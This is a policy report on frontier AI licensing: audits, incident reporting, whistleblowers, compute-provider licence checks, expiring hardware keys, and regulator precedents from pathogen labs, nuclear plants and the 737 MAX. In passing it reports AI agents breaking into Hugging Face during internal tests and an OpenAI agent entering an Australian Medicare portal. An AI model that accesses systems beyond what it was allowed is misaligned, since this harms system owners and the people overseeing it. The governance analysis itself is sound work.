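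Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would go further than either Warner's July bill or the executive order. Federal experts would write safety standards, and no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that government and independent experts would keep testing, and that developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need. The audit would work much like a deployment licence, with an auditor taking the role of the licensing official. The framework is an outline, but Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee and could become its chair in January.

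| Arrangement | Who examines | When | Does a bad result stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | On request, if it has grounds | Only if the Commission then uses Article 93 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | A licensed private assessor | At least every six months, and on Commerce's order | Only if the Secretary then issues an emergency order |
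| Warner's July bill | The NSA | From 21 days before release | No |
| Cantwell's framework | Independent auditors, with continuing tests by government and outside experts | Before release and afterwards | Yes |

A check tied to release comes too late for some dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. Warner's July bill would not yet have given the NSA access to that model. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use, which is a good reason to prefer it to a pre-release test if Congress will pass only one.

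### Scarce experts and valuable secrets

All these arrangements need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, where pay is far higher than at universities. It also reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, so even a well-staffed assessor may need the developer's machines to run its tests.

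The US government has made its own shortage of expert staff worse. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, says that officials hired someone who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, and fired him within days. The rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

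Under OpenAI's federal proposal, a developer could release its model if the Center missed its evaluation deadline, even for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the check would therefore be only as strong as the Center's capacity. Suppose a proper evaluation takes one team four weeks and developers release 20 models a year. Two teams could just manage those 80 weeks of work if the launches were evenly spaced, but developers tend to launch in response to each other, and three models in one month would overwhelm both teams. Letting the evaluator extend the deadline once, with a written reason, would remove most of the incentive to rush the evaluation.

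NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected that the audits in the June draft of the federal bill could expose developers' secrets, according to ArcaMax. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this concern. Developers can require compliance auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. IVOs face narrower restrictions and must describe in their reports any that materially limited their work. Journalists and competitors could not get the assessments through freedom-of-information requests.

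Giving the government a copy of the weights is riskier. In 2015 the US personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and a frontier model would be a much more attractive target. Warner's July bill would require access to the weights without saying where they should be kept. Letting the NSA's testers work on the developer's machines would be safer, provided they can choose the tests and keep the results.

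### The Medicare portal

Inspectors cannot see every incident, so most laws also require developers to report them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not discover this until August, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour period begins when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. OpenAI would have had to report in August if the episode counted as a "loss of control", a term the bill does not define. The report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill does not require anyone to tell a foreign government that a model has entered its system.

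The longer delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to look for incidents, and even a small reason not to. Congress could instead start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident, and require developers to monitor their agents' activity and keep the logs. An inspector could then check the logs for incidents the company missed.

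Vague definitions also delay reports, because a company's lawyers can spend weeks deciding whether an event counts. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. A list of concrete events, such as any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer, would be easier to apply than the term "loss of control".

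### What whistleblowers add

An employee may know about a deleted test result that sampling records would not catch. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where a whistleblower can claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden.

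*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that California and EU law already combine incident reporting with whistleblower protection. California's protection mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it could leave out an engineer who finds a problem by chance.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to Commerce confidentially. But Commerce would not have to read these reports, though it would have to review those from developers. Nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source of a report.

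The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees who reasonably believed something was wrong and reported it to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress. Companies could no longer use arbitration clauses to keep disputes with them private. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but criticizes it for covering only employees, former employees and independent contractors. The bill also offers whistleblowers no reward. The health-care figures suggest a reward would help, though AI researchers who would forfeit shares worth millions might need a very large one.

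### How anyone would know that inspection works

A regulator that finds few violations can't tell from its own figures whether the industry is careful or it is missing nearly everything. Evidence from other industries is somewhat encouraging. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces picked at random for safety inspections with similar ones that were not picked, and found that inspection cut injuries by 9.4%. Adding inspections may achieve less. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) roughly doubled the number of pollution inspections at randomly chosen plants, with little effect on average emissions. The regulator had already been visiting the worst plants, so the extra visits went to less serious cases.

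There are too few frontier developers for a trial of this kind, but a regulator could test its inspectors directly. With a developer's agreement, it could plant a falsified test result or evidence of an unreported incident in the records and see whether the inspectors found it. The size of any fine depends on p, the chance of being caught, and the measured detection rate could replace guesses about p.

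A regulator could also estimate how many incidents go undetected by comparing what different sources find. Suppose inspectors discover 20 incidents in a year, whistleblowers report 15, and five appear on both lists. The inspectors found a third of the incidents that whistleblowers reported. If they also found a third of all incidents, there were about 60, of which about 30 appeared on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to notice the same obvious incidents, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum.

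## Can sanctions reach a developer through its computing supply?

A regulator could tell cloud companies to stop serving a developer that has lost its licence. This could affect even a developer that ignores the regulator, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and many developers rent at least some of theirs from cloud companies. Microsoft called for checks on large cloud customers in 2023. Later that year, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described how such checks might work, drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea and proposed an explicit enforcement role for providers.

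A licensing law would make a cloud provider's job much easier, because the provider could look up a customer's licence in a public register within minutes but has no good way to judge whether the customer's next model is safe.

### From identity check to suspension

Suppose developers need a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A provider would take five steps:

1. Identify the customer. The provider collects proof of incorporation and the names of the directors and "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control the company. Otherwise a developer without a licence could rent chips through a shell company.
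2. Detect large use. The provider converts the chip-hours on its bills into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Verify the licence. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks the regulator's register, and supplies no more computing if it finds no valid entry.
4. Report. The provider tells the regulator about customers that fit a high-risk profile, for example because nobody can establish where their money comes from.
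5. Suspend service. When the regulator withdraws a licence, it notifies every provider, and each one closes the developer's account or reduces the computing available to it.

Computing providers could easily cut off a sanctioned developer, because they already cut off customers who don't pay. They would be less willing to cut off a customer that pays them hundreds of millions of dollars, so the law would need penalties for providers too. Egan and Heim write that US banks largely neglected their duty to report large cash transactions from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

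Existing law gives courts part of this power. A federal injunction binds anyone who has notice of it and is in "active concert" with the defendant. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a judge in New York held that this covered Cloudflare, which was providing internet services to a music site whose operators were under a court order. A cloud company that knowingly kept running a forbidden training job could face the same argument. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would also bind such helpers, so the Commerce Department could probably send the cloud company a copy to give it notice. Neither injunctions nor emergency orders would stop an unlicensed developer that nobody had detected, which is the main reason to add customer checks.

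### The threshold in chips and days

A provider can estimate a customer's total operations by multiplying the number of chips, the useful operations each performs per second, and the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job, some 40% of its theoretical maximum. Over a day's 86,400 seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip, so

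10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

A customer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. The provider's warnings would come on days 48 and 77, leaving the provider 19 days after the second one to check the licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the job would cost about $139 million, and Egan and Heim point out that purchases on this scale usually go through a sales team.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same run would take 60,000 H100s about 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. If a provider assumed this slower rate for a customer that achieved the faster one, it would record 10^26 operations when the customer had performed almost 1.9 × 10^26. The regulator should therefore prescribe the conversion for each type of chip. Using the theoretical maximum would be safest, because errors would then trigger the licence check too early rather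 than too late.

A customer's total computing use is also larger than its biggest training run. Developers test many designs before the final run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times the computing of that run. A customer whose total reaches 10^26 operations might have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25, or might have trained nothing and used all of it to answer users' questions. It therefore makes more sense to ask a customer that crosses the threshold for an explanation than to cut it off automatically.

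### What a provider can see

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six providers, say the information the companies collect for billing and maintenance could still reveal a good deal.

| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Who is renting | Yes, with false documents or shell companies |
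| Chips rented and hours used | The most operations the customer could have performed | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether many chips are working on one job | Partly, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Whether the job looks like training | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Which model it is, what data it uses and which tests the developer ran | The provider normally can't see this |

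A large training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a nearly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular ways, and send little to the internet. In one experiment, software that analysed such signals distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, on far smaller machines and without anyone trying to hide anything.

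Even 95% accuracy might be too low. If providers hosted 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them frontier training runs, and the software misjudged 5% of each kind, it would catch 19 of the 20 runs but also flag 49 other jobs. Only 28% of its alarms would be right. Because the customers are few and large, the provider could phone the customer about each alarm before telling the regulator.

Providers could probably distinguish training from serving users, so they could enforce a suspension that covered only training. They could not reliably enforce a ban on one model, because they can't tell apart a developer's models running on the same rented chips. If a developer running five models lost its licence for one, the provider would have to close the whole account or trust the developer to switch off the right model.

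"Confidential computing" may eventually let a developer prove which model it was running while keeping the weights secret. It relies on a sealed area in some chips that can run a program and certify facts about it without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had yet fully tested these methods for this purpose in commercial use.

### A rule for foreign customers only

The United States came closest to adopting customer checks in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed the rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make sure that foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers' transactions that could be used to train large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks.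 After an investigation, the department could order providers to close or restrict accounts held by particular foreign hackers, or by customers from a country where many such people operate.

The rule would not apply to an American developer renting computing power from an American company. It relies on emergency powers over foreign transactions, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover domestic customers. The power to close accounts applies only to people or countries with a record of malicious cyber activity, so it would not let officials stop a foreign customer merely because its next model might be dangerous.

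Cloud companies and their allies objected even to this version. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule's key terms were too loosely defined and that the record contained little evidence it would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubted that identity checks would stop sophisticated attackers, since the Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had used valid accounts (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). These are good criticisms of a rule that covers every foreign customer who rents a small server. They apply much less to checks on the few companies that can spend $139 million on one computing job, though a foreign government could still use one of those companies as a front.

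The Commerce Department's proposed rule was based on two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, and it covers identity checks but not reports on AI training. The second was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a copy of the text from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised.

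In its January 2025 export rule, the Biden administration told cloud companies to treat requests from certain foreign-owned customers for help training an advanced model as a "red flag", according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The most likely successor is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would extend Commerce's licences and penalties to remote use of controlled chips, which now falls outside the export rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The bill was still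 moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) appeared, and will lapse when this Congress ends if it hasn't passed. Even if it passes, its licences would control foreign access to chips but would not require an American developer to manage its risks.

### Hardware in the licensing designs

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 proposal would create a hardware permit and a register of high-performance AI chips. Anyone who bought, sold or moved such a chip would have to file a form. A regulator could then compare the chips delivered to a company with the data centres it had declared, and ask about any chips that were unaccounted for. Heim and colleagues also suggest a chip register, as a check on providers that understate how much computing they have.

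ControlAI's proposal would license the operators of large computing facilities as well as the developers. An operator that kept serving a developer whose licence had been withdrawn could then lose its own, which would hurt its business far more than losing one customer. This gives a regulator a better threat than a fine. The threat is less credible against a large cloud company, because revoking its licence would also disconnect banks, shops and government departments that have nothing to do with AI. A licence limited to the company's AI clusters would avoid most of that disruption.

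### Keys that expire

A regulator could do without the provider's cooperation if the chips enforced the licence. In what O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call "offline licensing", a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. In outline, the system might run like this:

1. The manufacturer gives every chip its own identity and a public key, a number that can check the regulator's digital signature but can't be used to forge it.
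2. The regulator signs a short message that names the chip and states how long it may run, or how many operations it may perform.
3. The chip checks the signature and starts work. A counter that can only move forwards records what it has used, so the owner can't load an old licence again.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new one.

The regulator can revoke a developer's licence by not renewing its keys, without entering the building or finding out which cloud company owns the chips. But the chips keep running until their current keys expire. After the regulator decided to stop the training run in the earlier example, the developer could still complete 93% of it with newly issued 90-day keys, or about 7% with seven-day keys. Keys that expire very quickly carry a different risk, because a failure at the regulator's office could shut down every data centre waiting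 for a renewal.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more adaptable version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A second processor, sealed in the same case as the AI chip, would check everything that passed in and out. It could require an unexpired licence only for jobs above a certain size, so that a university with a few chips would not need one. The processor would also need regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if they did not arrive. The regulator could shorten the interval in a crisis. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

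Some parts of the design already exist. Nvidia's H100 can certify certain facts about the software it runs, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. The hard part is protecting a chip from an owner who can work on it in a laboratory and spend heavily on breaking it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues list tampering, privacy, cost and long development times among the unsolved problems. The design also does not cover chips that companies have already bought without the sealed processor, so bringing most frontier computing under control would take several years of replacements.

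Nvidia opposes building kill switches into chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that one would be a gift to hackers. The objection is serious because a single stolen signing key could let an attacker stop a large part of the world's AI computing at once. Requiring several independent bodies to sign each command would reduce the risk, and Petrie and colleagues would allow control by a group of states. A legislature would be unwise to rely on such a system for revocation until someone has built one and skilled attackers have failed to break it.

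### Developers that own their data centres

Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside company can refuse to serve them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, but then the developer would be checking its own licence. The problem is milder when a developer's computing provider is also an investor. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, and a provider that shares in a developer's profits has a motive to overlook a violation.

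The regulator would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and its own orders, as it would without a compute scheme. It could also stop a defiant company from buying new chips, but this would work slowly because the company could keep training with the chips it had. Blocking Google's supply would be harder still, because Google designs its own AI chips and the regulator would need to cut it off from the factories that make them.

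The most serious gap in this approach is that licence checks by computing providers would not reach developers that own their data centres. The richest developers can best afford to build their own, and they are also the ones that fines deter least. If the checks made renting less attractive, more developers might decide to build. The checks would still catch newcomers and companies that rent part of their computing, so they are worth having, but a regulator couldn't rely on them against the largest firms.

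### Moving or splitting the work

A developer that loses its American provider may look for one abroad. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres large enough for a big training run, most of them owned by American companies. Congress could require those companies to follow the same rules overseas. It could not regulate foreign-owned clouds unless their governments cooperated, but a developer might struggle to find 30,000 spare chips there at short notice.

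Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with similar oversight. The United States and its allies could attempt this because they control most of the chip supply chain, but recent American policy has not built the necessary controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

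A developer could also avoid the checks by dividing a training run among several providers and staying below the threshold at each. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people began splitting their deposits to avoid these reports, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Heim and colleagues argue that splitting would be difficult for AI developers because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold were just above what the current generation needs, a developer would have to use more than ten large providers to hide the training of the next one.

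That argument works well for a training run of 10^27 operations but badly for one only slightly over 10^26, which a developer could split between two providers. Training across distant sites is also becoming more practical. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents. That run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, so it shows only that the method works on a small scale.

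By comparing customer lists, providers could detect a developer that splits its computing among them to stay under the threshold. Cryptographic methods would let two providers find the customers they share without revealing the others. They would need assurance from the antitrust authorities first, because competitors who exchange customer information can easily end up fixing prices. It would be simpler for each provider to report any customer above a tenth of the threshold to the regulator, which could add up the totals.

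### Models that need less computing

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years, too few for providers to check its developer's licence.

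The regulator could lower the threshold to match. At 10^25 operations, a training run takes 96 days on 3,000 chips and costs about $14 million under the earlier assumptions, which far more companies can afford. Each reduction therefore extends the scheme beyond a few giants and makes it more like the broad Commerce rule that the cloud industry opposed. A compute threshold gives the regulator some years of useful control over the most capable models, but it won't stop a particular dangerous ability from eventually becoming widespread.

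Cutting off computing is also less effective against a model that already exists. A developer with millions of users needs huge numbers of chips to serve them, so closing its accounts would end most public use within hours. But one server with eight good chips can run a copy of some of the largest open models, and 30,000 chips would fill 3,750 such servers. Anyone who has stolen or downloaded the weights could run a few copies without coming near a threshold designed for training.

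### Who controls the switch

Customers may reasonably fear that licence checks will turn into surveillance. Heim and colleagues note that American intelligence orders already covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry. The European Union's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy.

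Supporters reply that the checks need only identities, chip-hours and similar records, most of which the provider already has, and that they would affect few customers. A provider could also keep the records itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on customers in an allied country to that country's government. These limits would protect ordinary users quite well but would do less for developers, since the size and timing of a training run are valuable secrets even if nobody reads the code.

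The three largest American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop AI models, so a duty to check licences would give them information about rivals and a possible excuse to cut those rivals off. Small cloud companies might find the duties too expensive and leave the market, which would make the large ones even more powerful. Financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, according to Egan and Heim, although banks have to check millions of customers and a compute provider would have to check only a few.

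Congress could reduce this danger by leaving providers no discretion. A provider would cut off a customer only if the register showed no valid licence or the regulator ordered it to in writing, and it would have to keep the compliance records from its own AI researchers. The power would then lie with the government, which could use it to stop a company it disliked faster than it could with a fine or prosecution. Developers would need a way to challenge a cut-off in court within days, because one that loses its chips for two months in the middle of a training run may never catch up.

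## Do regulators use the powers they hold?

A regulator could hold all the powers described so far and never use them. Critics of licensing also fear that officials will use them against companies they dislike. No agency has yet licensed frontier AI, so the evidence must come from other fields. US agencies have licensed pathogen laboratories, nuclear reactors and aircraft for decades, and official records and outside reviews show when they acted, how fast, and what made them hesitate.

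### Many inspections, few suspensions

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) run it together. A laboratory has to "register", but officials inspect it first and can refuse, so the registration is really a licence. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sets out the sanctions:

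- Corrective action plan: a laboratory with many or repeated faults agrees to a timetable for repairs. It can decline, but must then fix everything within 30 days.
- Immediate action: officials stop work in one room, by one researcher or on one pathogen.
- Suspension: the laboratory stops all work but may keep its pathogens in secure storage.
- Revocation: the laboratory loses its registration because it cannot or will not comply.
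- Referral: the programme passes the case to offices that can impose fines, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

Officials can move quickly. USDA's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), a letter to a laboratory unnamed in the released copy, suspended all work there on 19 February, four weeks after an inspection ended. A similar letter three weeks later, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suspension of Registration* (2021), took effect on the day it was dated.

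They seldom go that far, as the programme's annual reports for 2015, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024 show.

| Year | Registered laboratories | Inspections | New suspensions | Referrals for fines | Matters passed to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 2018 | 253 | 206 | 5, all partial | 4 | 9 |
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

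The reports for 2016, 2017 and 2021 add seven suspensions. That makes 16 in the seven years to 2021, or about 0.9% of registered laboratories a year.

So few suspensions could mean that laboratories are careful or that officials are lenient. The best evidence is *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. It covers 500 CDC inspections between 2013 and 2015. Inspectors recorded 8,111 possible violations, with a median of 22 per laboratory. Some would have been minor, such as an outdated staff list. The CDC took formal action against 40 of the 275 laboratories. It suspended four registrations, all of which it later restored, and did not refuse or revoke any.

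According to *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, the CDC's summary of an internal review in 2015, the CDC's enforcement options were limited and hard to match to the seriousness of a violation, so most cases ended in a negotiated plan. This supports the case for giving an AI regulator a full range of sanctions, including partial suspensions.

Criminal referrals have produced very little. The programme referred 91 matters to the FBI between 2015 and 2020. By the time the annual reports appeared, the FBI had closed 80 without finding a crime or a need to act, and 11 were still open. Many such referrals concern inventory errors. The best-known prosecution in the field, the 2003 case against plague researcher Thomas Butler, began after he reported 30 vials missing. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague-related charges and convicted him mainly of fraud over research contracts.

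Officials were also easier on their own department. GAO's *Improved Oversight of Dangerous Pathogens Needed to Mitigate Risk* found that the programme had referred various laboratories for failing to kill pathogens completely, but did not refer HHS for two such incidents in 2014. USDA inspects the CDC's laboratories to avoid this conflict of interest. An AI regulator would need a similar arrangement for models that its own department builds or relies on.

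### Texas A&M and Fort Detrick

In early 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University fell ill after contact with Brucella, a bacterium on the programme's list. In April three others tested positive for exposure to Q fever, which is also on the list. The law required the university to report both incidents promptly, but it did not. The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that the university disclosed the Brucella infection a year late, and that the Q fever cases came to light through documents obtained by the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group.

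The CDC inspected the laboratory soon after the Brucella report and on 30 June 2007 ordered it to stop all work on listed pathogens. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. The order came less than three months after the first report, but about 16 months after the infection.

HHS settled with Texas A&M for a $1 million fine in February 2008. It could have demanded up to $500,000 for each of more than a dozen alleged violations, or over $6 million in total, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The university had offered $10,000 the previous September, and most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. When the university settled, the suspension had lasted more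 than seven months, and it paid in the hope of ending it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). The suspension probably did more than the threat of a fine to raise the university's offer from $10,000 to $1 million.

The CDC was evidently willing to halt pathogen work at a laboratory that mattered to national defence. The Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, sterilised its wastewater with a steam plant until a flood damaged the plant in May 2018. The chemical system that replaced it leaked. In June 2019 the CDC's inspectors themselves found mechanical faults and staff who were not following safety procedures, and in July the CDC halted all work there on listed pathogens. The laboratory restarted some research in November and returned to full operation at the end of March 2020, more than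 eight months after the halt. The halt is almost certainly the one new suspension in the 2019 figures, which do not name the laboratory.

Inspectors missed a longer-running failure at another Army site. For more than a decade, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. A private laboratory in Maryland discovered live spores in one of them in May 2015, and the Pentagon eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories. Self-reporting may also be unreliable. HHS OIG found that 73% of laboratories had reported no theft, loss or release in three years. CDC officials worried that some were underreporting, and the inspector general added that some might not understand what they had to report. On this record, the programme's main weakness is finding violations, since it usually acts within weeks once it has found a serious one.

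### Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio keep running despite a warning. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but as a compromise the agency agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

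In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining roughly three-eighths of an inch thick still contained the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

That December, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the compromise largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The agency had also come to demand almost proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law let it act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. FirstEnergy made this worse by misleading the NRC about its earlier inspections.

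The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, the agency's largest fine up to then, and the company agreed to pay another $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution. The plant had to stay shut until the NRC was satisfied in March 2004, and repairs and replacement power cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, roughly 18 times the two payments combined.

The NRC became much stricter after the plant stopped in February 2002, although its powers had not changed. Officials had felt they had to justify stopping the plant while it was running, but once it had stopped, FirstEnergy had to justify restarting it. This is strong evidence for putting the burden of proof on the developer before a model runs, because officials may apply a weaker standard to a model already in use.

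The NRC has acted firmly when the violation was plain. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a warning. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, an FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and thought this would be enough while Boeing rewrote the software.

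A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. That evening the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. It issued an emergency order on 13 March, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two crashes. The order came 135 days after the first crash and lasted 20 months.

Delegated certification had left the FAA poorly placed to judge the danger. Boeing employees approved much of the design on the agency's behalf, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful the flight-control software had become. Prosecutors accused a Boeing pilot of hiding this, but a jury acquitted him. A House committee that investigated the crashes published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this approval work, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled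 their own engineers at Boeing's request. An outside AI assessor would not have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's employees, but would have a milder one if the developer chose and paid it.

The FAA has since acted more forcefully. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing certify individual MAX aircraft as fit to fly, though it began returning part of that work to Boeing in 2025. It grounded MAX 9 aircraft within a day of the panel blowout in January 2024, then capped Boeing's production at 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025.

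### What makes a regulator hesitate

| Case | Power used | From the regulator's first warning to the halt | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M | Suspension | Under 3 months | More than 7 months |
| Fort Detrick | Suspension | About a month | 4 months until a partial restart, 8 until a full one |
| Davis-Besse | Negotiated shutdown, then refusal to allow a restart | 6 months | 2 years |
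| 737 MAX | Emergency order | 4½ months | 20 months |

The regulators acted fastest when something had plainly gone wrong, such as an unreported infection, a leaking wastewater system or a hole in an aircraft. They were slower when they had to weigh an estimated risk against a definite cost to a company. Much of the danger from frontier AI is an estimated risk of this kind. A regulator modelled on these agencies would probably respond well to a stolen model or an escaped AI agent, but might hesitate to act on a test suggesting that a model could help someone make a virus.

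The pathogen figures suggest that the regulator usually negotiates and occasionally suspends. They are a fairer sample than Davis-Besse and the 737 MAX. Those cases are famous because regulators mishandled them, so they cannot show how often agencies hesitate.

None of these cases shows officials closing a business out of spite. But reviewers usually investigate an agency after an accident, when they are looking for lax enforcement, so they might miss unfair treatment of an unpopular company. The June 2026 export-control halt of Anthropic's models is a better reason to worry about abuse than anything in the three fields, because it rested on thin evidence and came during a separate dispute with the company.

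### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

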